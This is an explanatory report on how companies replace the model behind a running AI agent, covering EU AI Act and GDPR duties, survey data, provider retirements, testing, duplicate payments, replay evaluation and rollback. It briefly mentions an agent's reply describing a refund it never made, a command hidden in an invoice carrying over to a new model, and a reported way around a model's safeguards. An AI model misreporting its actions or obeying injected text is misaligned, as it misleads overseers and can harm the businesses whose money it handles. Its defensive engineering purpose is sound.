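Two recommendations are relevant to replacing an agent's model. The first is that deployers should re-attest an agent's credentials when its underlying model changes, meaning they confirm again that the agent using them is the one they approved. The second is that companies should relax approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates reliability. Suppose the invoice agent has worked well for six months and may now pay up to $20,000 without a sign-off. The old model produced that record, so the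 company has good reason to lower the limit until the new model has its own record. Bengio and colleagues leave the retirement of agents, including how to preserve their audit evidence, to future work.

### Reversal, reviewers and deletion

Neither the AI Act nor Singapore's checkpoints set a minimum for how much of an agent's work a company must be able to undo. Article 14 covers reversing a system's *output*, which the Act defines to include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. If an agent rejects an applicant, a recruiter can reverse the decision by putting her back on the list, but the agent has already emailed her and she may have accepted another job. The article sets no deadline for the reversal and no limit on how much the person affected may lose.

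Singapore's framework has a person approve irreversible actions beforehand and lets the organization decide where to place the checkpoints. The Consensus goes furthest, with the principle that people can safely reverse an agent's actions at any point. This is impossible to meet as a general requirement because it would rule out sending email. A company still has to sort its agent's actions by reversibility itself, for example with Waghmare and Sufi's classes.

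The standard for reviewers is just as open. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support, but no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. After an hour of approvals, a trained manager with full authority to overrule the agent might miss as many errors as Anthropic's testers did and arguably still meet the wording of Article 26. Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but a reviewer who is aware of it may still miss errors. A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by occasionally planting a wrong invoice or an unjustified rejection among their cases, and it can set its own minimum.

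The Act addresses the conflict between keeping logs and protecting personal data but doesn't resolve it. The six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The GDPR prohibits keeping personal data longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to deletion, but that right doesn't cover data a company needs to meet a legal obligation. The AI Act therefore defers to the GDPR, which makes an exception for legal obligations such as those in the AI Act.

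Suppose a rejected applicant asks the logistics company after two months to delete her data. The duty to keep logs is probably a good reason to retain the entries that record how the agent ranked her, but it is a much weaker reason to keep every copy of her CV. After six months, the company needs another reason to keep the entries too, for example that she still has time to bring a discrimination claim. If it stores her CV separately from the log, it can delete the CV first.

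Under Article 26, deployers must use the provider's information about the system to prepare any data protection impact assessment the GDPR requires. That assessment is a good place to set a retention period for each kind of data, before the agent processes its first application.

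## What companies found when they replaced the model

Even where the law doesn't require a new assessment, replacing a model usually takes more than editing one setting. In October 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a production AI system within the previous year but kept the surrounding application. The table shows how much engineering work this took beyond changing the model.

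| Extra engineering work | Share of respondents whose company replaced a model |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 13% |
| More than that, but less than a few weeks | 17% |
| A few weeks, up to a month | 34% |
| More than a month | 36% |

Marshall gives the first and last figures and a total of 70% for the last two rows. The other two figures follow by subtraction, and the 17% may include people who didn't know.

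Of the same respondents, 55% said the new model performed at least as well as the old one. The other 45% said either that performance had dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company had gone back to the original model. Marshall doesn't report the two answers separately. Since 70% needed weeks of work and 55% had a good result, at least 25% had both. So companies do some of this work even when the replacement goes well, probably to make the new model perform well or to find out whether it does.

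The percentages are rough. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* says that an earlier edition of the survey, in June, had 101 respondents and that the sample was self-selected. If the October edition was about as large, about 47 people described a replacement, and the 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points even in a random sample. A "production AI system" also doesn't have to be an agent. VentureBeat didn't ask why companies replaced their models, which parts they reworked or whether they used a gateway, so the survey can't show whether good logs or narrow permissions shorten the work.

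### Why an application fits its old model

Engineers adjust an application's instructions until the model they have does what they want. Another model, even one from the same provider, may interpret those instructions differently, Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester warns in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*. He imagines a pricing agent that lowers a price after the company switches models, and the company sells 10,000 items at a price it didn't expect.

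The online shop could have a similar problem with refunds. Suppose its instructions tell the agent to refund items that arrive broken. The old model always asked the customer for a photo first, although nobody had told it to, and the shop came to rely on this. A new model may follow the same instructions just as closely and refund the customer without asking for a photo. Gualtieri recommends precise prompts and agents with few functions, but this would help here only if someone had noticed that the old model asked for photos and had written that down.

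Fine-tuning ties a company more closely to a particular model. It trains the model further on the company's own examples, which changes the model's weights. A replacement has different weights, so the company has to train again. PayPal was internally testing an agent that helps shoppers find and buy products, before releasing it to customers, when it moved to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning improved accuracy, but not by enough, Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, told VentureBeat. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because the work needs a specialist team and partly because the team would have to repeat it with each new model.

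Ben Kus, chief technology officer of Box, which sells software for storing and managing companies' files, attributes problems with replacing a model to the code around it. Engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, he says, and a new one "just maybe acts differently". He says executives often assume that a newer model will give better results and are often wrong.

Kimberly Bloomston, chief product and technology officer at the sales software company 6sense, says the hardest things to switch are fine-tuned models, prompts tuned to one model's quirks, evaluation history, and embeddings and their indexes. 6sense keeps all of these to a minimum. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that software can search for similar texts. Different embedding models produce numbers that aren't comparable, so a company that changes its embedding model has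 to convert all its documents again. It can usually keep the embedding model when it replaces the model that runs the agent, if it has kept the two separate.

These are the companies' own accounts, and none measured how much each cause contributed. But the companies agree that most of the difficulty lies in the application, not in the connection to the model.

### What a one-line change shows

An AI gateway is software between a company's applications and the model providers. It can translate requests into each provider's format, so an engineer can switch models by changing one line. Many gateways include a router, which chooses a model for each request. Adobe's marketing agent, for example, uses a cheaper model to select the relevant context and sends the prompt to a larger one.

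Without such a translation, the one-line change may fail. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted "minimal" as a setting for how much to reason, but two of the recommended replacements, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, don't offer it. Terra also supports tool calls through only one of OpenAI's interfaces, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

Even a perfect translation shows only that the new model receives requests and returns replies the harness can read. Suppose the shop's new model issues refunds without checking whether a colleague has already paid the customer. Each refund is a valid tool call for a permitted sum, so the payment provider accepts it and the gateway records no errors. The shop learns of the problem when it compares refunds with orders.

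The gateway company Tetrate sells an automatic mode that picks the model for each request. Varun Talwar, its chief technology officer, says some customers no longer care which model they get, but that Tetrate isn't yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. He says customers first try the mode with one team and make it their default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

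Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, is more cautious about live systems. In an open-source coding challenge, he would let a small model finish a task that a larger one had started. In production he would "probably stick to the existing model". (A company with open runs on the day of a replacement has to make this choice for each of them.)

### Turning a replacement into a regression test

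6sense tests each new agent in seven areas. The tests include pass-or-fail requirements and cover the full trace of the agent's steps. Bloomston says they turn a model replacement "from a leap of faith into a regression test". A regression test reruns cases with known correct results after a change to check whether anything has broken.

A test for an agent should specify the expected state of the business systems as well as the wording of the reply. A test case for the broken lamp could require one refund of $80, an order marked as refunded, one email to the customer and no other changes. The agent should work in a copy of the shop's systems, and the test should check the result there, because the reply can describe a refund that the model never made.

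The overall pass rate can hide a bad replacement. Here are invented results for 200 cases:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 182 | 8 |
| Old model fails | 8 | 2 |

Both models pass 190 of 200 cases (95%), but the new one fails eight that the old one passed. If those eight are duplicate refunds and the eight it fixed were clumsy emails, the shop should not switch. It should read each new failure and reject any replacement that adds a serious one, whatever its overall pass rate.

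Rare errors need many runs. If a model makes a wrong refund with probability *p* in each independent run, the probability of seeing none in *n* runs is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

*p ≈ 3/n*

An agent that completes 300 test runs without a wrong refund could still have a true error rate of about 1%. At that rate, a shop that handles 250 refunds a day would make two or three wrong ones daily. Companies therefore still need limits outside the model, even after a perfect test.

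A test set also reflects the model that was in use when engineers wrote it. They add a test when something goes wrong, so the set is full of the old model's mistakes and may contain none of the kind the new model makes. Running the new model on recent cases without letting it act can reveal some of its mistakes.

The company should store the tests where it can still use them after changing provider. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for such tests, for retirement on 30 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). That was 11 days before OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-5 in its API, the interface through which companies' software reaches the models. Customers who kept their tests only in the dashboard had to move them just when they needed them to test a replacement model.

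### Retirements with a date

OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5, its mini, nano and pro versions, and the older o3 and o3-pro. Requests to these models and their fine-tuned versions fail after 11 December.

Six months is a reasonable period, but OpenAI changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5 during it, from GPT-6.1 Sol in mid-November to GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December. A company that had spent a few weeks testing GPT-6.1 Sol then had to decide whether to start again. It could reasonably have stayed with GPT-6.1 Sol as long as OpenAI kept offering it. Replacing a model can also cost more. Moving from GPT-5 mini to its recommended replacement raises the price per million tokens from $0.25 to $1 for input and from $2 to $5 for output, so TecAdmin suggests trying a cheaper model first for simple, high-volume work.

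The same model can have different end dates on different services. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they sell through their clouds, and a model removed from a provider's chat product may remain available in its API. GPT-5.5 still had no API shutdown date on 1 December. Companies need to check the schedule for the service they buy.

Google planned to handle some retirements differently, by automatically sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026. An application keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost may change. This is probably better than an error for a chatbot, but an error is safer for an agent that moves money because it stops the process until someone has tested the new model. The rerouting could also make the audit record wrong if the harness logs only the model it requested.

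### Claude Fable 5 and the Cursor contract

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later, after the US government directed it to block foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers about a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers and keep its other models available. It did so because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

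Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic hadn't changed the core model, but had added a classifier, a separate program that blocks requests resembling the reported technique and redirects them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic described the new classifiers more broadly, as blocking "more cybersecurity tasks". An agent that examines software for vulnerabilities could therefore have passed all its tests on 11 June and behaved differently in July, under the same model name. The log should record which model answered each request, since a single run may now use two models.

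Customers had no notice of the suspension. A company that had kept its previous model in working order could switch back to it the same evening, but one that had removed the old prompts and settings had to rebuild them while its agent was out of service.

A dispute between two suppliers can have a similar effect. Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS incident, offers models from several providers. SpaceX bought it in August 2026, and OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the last day, and ruled out providing future models. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

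Customers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this would have worked for chat and ordinary agent requests, but not for background agents, automations or Cursor's interfaces for other software. A company that had built an unattended process on those functions would have had to change its model or its tool.

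The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (in French). On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family. Companies that had switched providers by early November didn't need to, but they couldn't have known that when they switched.

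Popular AI (2026) concluded in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that prompts, project rules, tools, tests and memory should keep working when one provider leaves. On contracts, Kjell Carlsson of the research firm Gartner advised companies in an interview with IT Brew to avoid long commitments and to agree at the start how they can take their data, models and agents with them.

### What pinning a version protects against

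To pin a version, a company uses a model's full, dated ID instead of an alias that may later point to another model. Pinning gives it control over when it adopts a new version, but little else:

| Event | What happens to a company that has pinned its version |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a new version or moves an alias | Nothing changes until the company decides to switch |
| The provider changes a safety classifier | The weights stay the same, but the provider may block some requests or redirect them |
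| The provider retires the version | Requests fail, or another model answers them |
| A government or the provider suspends the model | Requests fail, possibly within hours |
| The company edits its prompts, tools or data | The agent may behave differently with the same model |

Pinning is still worth doing, because without it a company may not notice that its model has changed. But pinning only postpones a replacement, so the company should use the time to test a successor. TecAdmin also recommends storing the model ID in one place, so that engineers don't have to search the code for it.

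A company that runs an open model on its own servers avoids retirements and most suspensions, because nobody else can withdraw its copy. But it has to supply the computing power and maintain the service itself, so this approach makes sense mainly for steady, well-defined work.

### An interchangeable component or a matched pair

Usage data suggest that many teams already treat models as interchangeable. Vercel, which runs a gateway, found that a typical model peaks within a month of release and has a "half-life" of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. Within a month of a model's peak, three in four teams that had used it had moved to another. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* reports that six in ten had changed provider.

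Clubic also gives the main objection, that the figures cover only customers of a product designed for easy switching. The figures also measure requests and spending, not how often companies replace the model in an existing process. A team can start a new project with the latest model and leave its old application unchanged. This fits the shares among Vercel's most widely used models, where Claude Haiku 5.5 had 22% and the older Haiku 4.5 still had 20%. The data are therefore compatible with VentureBeat's survey, since a company may need weeks to trust a model with refunds even if its developers can try it in an afternoon.

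Companies still have good reasons to want interchangeable models. A company that can switch can take advantage of lower prices, negotiate with its provider and keep operating if its model is suspended, as Fable 5 was. Switching becomes harder as the company tailors its software to one model.

The opposing view is that a model performs well or badly only together with a particular harness. This can be stated precisely. If *S(m, h)* is the score of model *m* in harness *h*, the gain from a replacement is

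*Δ(h) = S(new, h) − S(old, h)*

The recovery tests by Perera and colleagues suggest that *Δ* varies between harnesses, which would mean that models aren't truly interchangeable and that a company can't simply rely on a published comparison. In the task with a permanent breakdown, the more capable model improved the ordinary agent's results, worsened those of the modified SagaLLM and made no difference to RAC's. The tests were small, and the two models came from different providers.

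Box now tests models and harnesses in combination. Kus expects the harness to matter most and the choice among current frontier models to matter less, because all of them are very good. If he is right, a company has more to gain from improving its harness than from adopting each new model. His view is also compatible with treating models as interchangeable, provided the company tests each one in the harness it will use.

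The two views conflict less if a company makes the connection to the model easy to change but approves only specific combinations of model, harness and prompt for live work. Each combination then needs its own tests. Four models in three harnesses make twelve combinations, and running 200 cases five times on each takes 12,000 runs. Most companies should probably keep one approved combination and one tested fallback for each important process, and let routers choose freely where a person reads the answer and a mistake would do little harm.

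## Replacing the model in an invoice process that is already running

After choosing a new model, a company still has to move a live process onto it. In this invented example, the logistics company's invoice agent handles 1,200 invoices a day, and the provider will retire its model at the end of the month. The company plans to change models on a Monday two weeks before then, when 300 invoices will have open runs.

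The agent reads each invoice and matches it with an order and a delivery note. If the amount exceeds $10,000 or the bank account is new, it requests a sign-off. It then sends the payment to the bank, waits for confirmation, marks the invoice as paid in the accounting system and emails the supplier.

The company handles 1,200 invoices a day and has 300 open at any time, so the average invoice stays open for 300/1,200 of a day, or six hours. Most of the old model's runs would therefore finish within about a day if the company waited. But an approver on holiday can keep an invoice open for two weeks, by which time the old model will be gone.

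### Sorting the 300 open runs

The best choice for an open run depends on what the agent has already done outside its own software.

| Open runs | Finish on the old model | Restart on the new model | Hand over to the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 with no external effect yet | Safe, but delays the switch | Safe, and repeats only some reading | Possible, with little benefit |
| 30 between effects (payment sent, invoice not yet marked as paid) | Safest, and takes about an hour | May pay the supplier again | Safe only with a reliable record of completed effects |
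| 80 awaiting sign-off | Works if the approver answers before the model retires | Approvers have to answer a second request | Works if the approval stays tied to the exact payment |

The company should restart the 190. The agent has only read data for them, so a restart takes a few model calls, and the new model won't build on a match the old one left half finished.

The old model should finish the 30 runs already in progress. If the new model restarted them, it would find the invoices still listed as unpaid in the accounting system and could pay them again. If the old model suddenly becomes unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did in June, the harness can complete the runs without a model, because marking an invoice as paid and sending a standard email require no judgment. A clerk could also finish all 30 in an afternoon.

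The 80 are the best candidates for a handover, because nobody knows when the approvers will answer.

Software for long-running processes already offers similar choices when engineers change the code. According to Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, a "pinned" run finishes on the version where it started, while an "auto-upgrade" run moves to the new version. Temporal designed these settings for code changes, but they should also work for model changes if the company makes the model ID part of the version. Temporal warns that long pinned runs can keep an old version in service, which a company can tolerate with its own code but not with a model that an outside provider is about to retire.

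Chavis (2026), in *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*, describes a compromise for runs that last weeks. The run stays on its version until a natural break, where it saves its progress and starts a fresh history on the new version. In the invoice process, the wait for a sign-off is such a break.

### What the new model inherits

Suppose one of the 80 runs concerns invoice 7841, for $14,200. The new model could inherit the old model's structured state, transcript, permissions and pending approval.

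The structured state is a set of database fields: the supplier's number, the amount, the matching order, the steps completed and the time of the approval request. Any model can use these fields, and the harness can check them against the accounting system before it passes them on.

The transcript contains everything the old model read and wrote. It may be too long for the new model or in another provider's format, so engineers may want to summarize it. However, *Always-On Agents* warns that condensing stored information can remove the exact identifier a later action needs, even if the summary does well on tests of recall. For example, the summary "the pallet supplier's invoice is awaiting approval" may be accurate, but it doesn't include the identifier needed to pay that invoice.

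The transcript also contains the old model's conclusions. If the old model wrote on Friday that the supplier's new bank account "looks legitimate", the new model may treat this as fact on Monday. A command hidden in the invoice would carry over too. The harness should therefore pass on the structured fields and keep the transcript for lookup, labeling each conclusion with the model that reached it.

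The new model should not automatically inherit the old model's permissions. The company should give the new model's runs their own credential with a lower payment limit, and revoke the old credential when the old model's last run finishes. If both models used the same credential, the bank's records couldn't show which model had made a payment.

The pending approval applies to the payment, whichever model proposed it. If the treasurer approves $14,200 to a particular account for invoice 7841, the harness can make its usual last check for changes and send exactly that payment from the stored request, without using a model. If the new model proposes a different amount or account, the harness should cancel the old request and ask for a new approval.

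During the switch, the old and the new software may both be waiting for the treasurer's answer. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested what happens when several processes resume the same waiting approval at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action, and the other four settings came close. Two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all ten trials. Khan's remedy is a shared record in which the first process claims the approval, so the software can refuse the others before they act.

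### How a restored run can pay twice

A checkpoint lets a run resume after a crash, but the steps after the checkpoint run again. Durable execution goes further by recording every model output and tool result as the run proceeds. After a crash, the software reruns its code from the start and uses the recorded outputs instead of asking the model to make the same decisions again. Temporal (2025), which sells such software, gives the example of a travel agent that crashes after booking flights to Whistler. The restarted agent uses the record to move on to finding a hotel there, whereas without it the agent might choose Japan and book a second set of flights.

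This suits a model replacement because the old model's recorded decisions stay unchanged and the new model decides only what comes next. The surrounding code must take the same path as before when it receives the same outputs. If engineers change that code along with the model, an open run may stop with an error. As Temporal points out, resetting the run to a point before the change discards model calls the company has already paid for. In the invoice process, the reset could also repeat a payment.

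Khan tested five agent frameworks and found that no two behaved alike in what they repeated after an interruption. LangGraph did not repeat finished work after a pause for approval, but did after a forced crash. CrewAI repeated completed steps, although its documentation says a restored run won't. Developers who use LlamaIndex Workflows are told to make earlier steps safe to repeat. Khan worked alone and had not yet published the test code, so a company should check its own harness. One way is to stop a test run right after a payment to a dummy account, restart it and count the payments.

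Even with durable execution, the harness can send the same payment twice. This happens if the harness crashes after the bank accepts the payment but before storing the confirmation. When the run resumes, the record contains no result, so the harness sends the payment again.

The usual protection against paying twice is an idempotency key, but it fails if the model writes the key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob with a reference number it made up. A faulty reply from another service crashes the run. After the restore, the agent makes up a different reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000. If Bob controls the service that sent the faulty reply, he can cause the crash on purpose.

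Zheng and colleagues tested this with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detects duplicate payments by their reference. All ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test is small, but the same cause could plausibly lead to double payments well beyond it, because even the same model seldom writes exactly the same request twice, and a different model is even less likely to reproduce the original request.

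The harness should therefore compute the key from facts that don't depend on the model:

*key = H(supplier number ∥ invoice number ∥ "payment")*

*H* is a hash function, as in the audit log. For invoice 7841, the key is the same before and after the crash and under either model. If the company pays in instalments, it also has to include the instalment number.

The rest of the request should stay the same too. Under Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, reusing a key with different parameters produces an error. If the old model wrote "Invoice 7841" in the payment text and the new one writes "Inv. 7841", the second request fails. This is much better than a double payment, but it leaves the run stuck. The harness can avoid this by storing the original request and resending it unchanged.

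Keys also expire. In the first version of its API, Stripe may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with the same key as new. A run that crashes on Friday evening and resumes on Monday may no longer be protected against duplicate requests. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common standard under which receiving systems must publish any expiry policy. It is still a draft, so for now the company has to check each system's rules.

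For longer interruptions the company needs its own record of completed effects. The harness writes an entry before it sends a payment and updates the entry when the bank confirms. The entry then determines what happens when a run resumes:

| Entry for the payment of invoice 7841 | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| None | Stores the full request, marks it "about to send", then sends it |
| "About to send" | Asks the bank whether the payment exists before doing anything else |
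| "Confirmed" | Returns the stored confirmation to the model and does not pay |

This record has to be separate from the checkpoint. If the harness saved both together, restoring the run would also restore an old version of the record that doesn't include the payment.

Approvals can be reused in the same way. In another scenario from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and has it delete a different customer's data. The receiving system accepted both attempts at reuse when it checked only the approval's signature, but rejected both when it kept a list of used approvals.

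ACRFence would use a second model to compare each call made after a restore with the recorded call. If the two mean the same thing, it would return the recorded result. If they differ, it would block the new call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. Zheng and colleagues have not built it yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. For invoices, a key computed from the supplier and invoice number is simpler and probably safer, because those two details identify the payment. The key won't catch a bill that a supplier sends under two numbers, so the company still needs its ordinary check for duplicate invoices.

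### Replaying old invoices with the tools disabled

The company should have tested the new model thoroughly before that Monday. The easiest test is to replay logged cases. The harness gives the new model an old invoice and answers each tool call from the log, so nothing reaches the bank. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this "mock" replay. The replay report compares the two models' observations and inferences at each step, and their final verdicts.

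The comparison should focus on results, because two models may explain the same match in different words, and nearly identical text can contain a wrong account number. For industrial control systems, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using a separate validator, rather than text similarity, to decide whether to accept an update. It also predicts that a new model will break the required output format more often than it will reason worse. Format errors are easy to detect, so the company can fix them before working on harder problems.

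Replay becomes less useful as soon as the new model takes a different step. Suppose the old model looked up the order first, but the new one requests the supplier's earlier invoices. The log contains no response to that request. The harness can stop the test or return an error, but neither shows how the new model would have handled the invoice.

If the new model takes the logged step with probability *q* each time, the share of runs that still match the log after *k* steps is *qᵏ*. With *q* = 0.95 and ten steps, that is about 60%. The matching runs are likely to involve the easier invoices, on which the two models agree, so a pass rate based only on them would be too high.

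*The Replay Gap* (2026) measured the problem and found that when the switch comes early in a run, the new model departs from the log almost immediately. Statisticians can try to correct for this by giving more weight to logged runs that the new model would have been likely to produce:

*w = ∏ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)*

Here *π(aₜ | hₜ)* is the probability that a model takes action *aₜ* after the history *hₜ*, and the weight *w* is the product of the ratios for all steps. Over 50 steps, a few runs end up with nearly all the weight and largely determine the estimate. The correction also needs logged examples of the actions the new model would take, which the log may not contain.

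*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a simulator to supply the missing part of each run. For invoices, a copy of the accounting system seems the better choice. The company can restore the copy to the system's state on the day the invoice arrived, and the new model can then look up any record it contains.

Replay works best for a single decision. *Chronicle* (2026) turns a recorded failure into a permanent test by running new code at chosen steps and taking everything else from the record. Its tests covered only six failures and only code changes, but the idea should also work for a change of model. If the old agent once paid an invoice despite a missing delivery note, the company can give the new model the record up to just before the payment and check whether it requests the note.

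### Parallel running and a small live share

In the next test, both models receive today's invoices, but only the old one can act on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends such "shadow" deployments for high-risk uses. The new model gets a read-only credential, and the harness stores the payments the new model proposes without sending them.

Both models have to receive the same data. If the old model has already paid an invoice, the new one will get it marked as paid and propose nothing, which looks like a disagreement. The harness should therefore run the new model first or give it a snapshot of the data from before the old model ran.

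If the models disagree on 3% of 1,200 invoices a day, someone has to read 36 cases, which takes almost two hours at three minutes each. Both models can be wrong when they agree, so the reviewer should also check a few of those cases. A parallel run also doesn't cover the later steps, because a payment that was never sent produces no real confirmation.

To test those steps, the company has to let the new model pay real invoices. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt 5–10% of the traffic at first, watching it for 24 to 48 hours and restoring the old prompt if the results get worse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes that the system switch back automatically, for instance after an unusual pattern of tool calls.

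For the invoice agent, 5% is 60 invoices a day. The company could choose them at random and lower the limit for payments without a sign-off from $10,000 to $2,000. It could also hold these payments until the evening, so that a clerk can check them before they reach the bank.

But 48 hours is too short. At 60 invoices a day, it yields only 120 cases, and even if all of them are correct, the true error rate could still be about 2.5%.

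### What 300 correct invoices prove

After five days the live share has produced 300 invoices. Suppose the clerk finds no errors. The company can then be 95% confident that the error rate *p* is below about 1%, based on the rule of three, the approximation *p ≈ 3/n* used earlier for test runs.

An error rate at the 1% limit would still mean 12 wrong invoices a day out of 1,200. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 correct cases, which would take 50 days at 60 a day. If the clerk finds one error among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

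The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If 200 of the 300 invoices come from one supplier and have the same layout, those 200 are closer to one test repeated 200 times. The cases must also be representative of future work. A week in the middle of the month may include no credit notes, foreign currencies or month-end rush. The company should add such cases and report their results separately.

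The clerk can miss errors too. If she catches a share *c* of them, the limit becomes about

*p ≈ 3 / (n × c)*

With *c* = 0.6, the catch rate assumed earlier for careful reviews, 300 invoices without a detected error put the limit at 1.7%.

### Going back to the old model

Suppose that on the fifth day a supplier's accountant calls about an overpayment. The new model has been ignoring credit notes, which reduce what the company owes, and the clerk missed the mistake. Engineers can send all new invoices to the old model within seconds. Temporal calls this "instant rollback", but it changes only which version handles the work from then on, so the suppliers still have the money.

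To recover the overpaid money, the company has to know which payments the new model made. The date isn't enough, because both models were running that week and together handled 6,000 invoices. If each log entry records the model version, one search finds the 300 invoices that went to the new model. Comparing these with open credit notes might then reveal nine overpayments totaling $5,400. The company can compensate for the errors by deducting the overpayments from the suppliers' next invoices.

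The tag has to be on every step, since two models may have worked on the same invoice. If the old model matched an invoice and the new one paid it, any matching error was the old model's. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends recording the versions of the prompt, the tool software and the policy as well as the model. Even with complete tags, the search only finds payments to check, so the company should also check some of the old model's payments to see whether it ignored credit notes too.

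Switching back to the old model also leaves open runs, this time started by the new model, and the company has to sort them in the same way. Under Zhai and colleagues' rollback rule, it could keep a correct match and drop only the wrong payment proposal, although they didn't test the rule on a change of model.

After the end of the month, the company can no longer return to the old model. It needs another tested model as a fallback, or enough clerks to process the urgent invoices by hand.

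### Whether the controls make a model replaceable

Auditability, reversibility and human governance each reduce the risk of trying a new model. For the live share, a simple formula shows how:

*expected loss per day = n × p × L × (1 − r)*

Here *n* is the number of invoices the new model handles, *p* its error rate, *L* the loss per error and *r* the share of the loss that the company recovers. Good logs supply test cases and let the company estimate *p*. Reversibility raises *r*. Governance limits *n* and *L*, because someone decides how many invoices the new model gets and how much it may pay without a sign-off.

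With 60 invoices a day, an error rate of 1%, a limit of $2,000 per invoice and half the money recovered, the expected loss is at most $600 a day. If the company gave the new model all 1,200 invoices with a limit of $10,000 and couldn't recover anything, the expected loss would be up to $120,000 a day. The smaller loss lets the company try a model whose error rate it doesn't know precisely yet.

Limits set outside the model should also still apply after the model is replaced. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes controls that govern what an agent may do without changing the model's behavior, so a $2,000 limit works the same way for any model. In tests of the central component, delegated authority never exceeded its limits and each decision took a few microseconds. Tallam leaves testing with a live agent to future work.

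But these controls don't make the new model good at processing invoices. If it misreads the company's instructions, somebody still has to rewrite them. Logs may help engineers find the problem sooner, but companies would still have to do much of the work reported in VentureBeat's survey.

Some controls also depend on the old model. If the agent normally makes eight tool calls per invoice, a monitor might be set to raise an alarm at 15. If the new model normally makes 16, the alarm will go off on normal invoices. If it normally makes four, a run could go badly wrong without reaching 15. *Recursive Governance* (2026) addresses this problem for a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a stored baseline. It requires the company to suspend the agent when the provider releases a new version, build a new baseline and test it again, with no exceptions for the two highest risk tiers.

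Suspension is reasonable if the model changes without warning. In a planned replacement, it would needlessly add 1,200 invoices to the backlog each day, because the company can collect the new baseline during the parallel run. If the company has pinned the model version, a new release doesn't affect the agent until the company switches to it.

An outdated approval threshold is harder to notice. The company may have chosen $10,000 because the old model's mistakes below that amount were rare and small. The new model might read an invoice for 9,000 yen as $9,000, and every such payment would go out without a sign-off even though the threshold works as configured. A random sample of small payments would reveal these errors, so the company should increase the sample after a replacement and keep the approval threshold lower until it has enough results.

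Logs can tie a company to its model provider. If the only detailed record is on the provider's servers or in the provider's own format, another provider's model may not be able to replay it. This is another reason for the harness to write the log itself, in a provider-independent format.

The evidence that these controls make replacement easier is indirect. Khan and Zheng and colleagues tested how runs resume, and *The Replay Gap* examines errors in evaluation. None of them measured whether companies with better controls replace models faster or with fewer mistakes, and VentureBeat's survey didn't cover controls. Comparing companies could mislead, because those with good logs probably also have more experienced engineers. A company with several similar processes could run a fairer test by adding the controls to a random half of them before the next replacement. It could then compare the two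 halves by weeks of work, number of wrong payments and amount of money it failed to recover.
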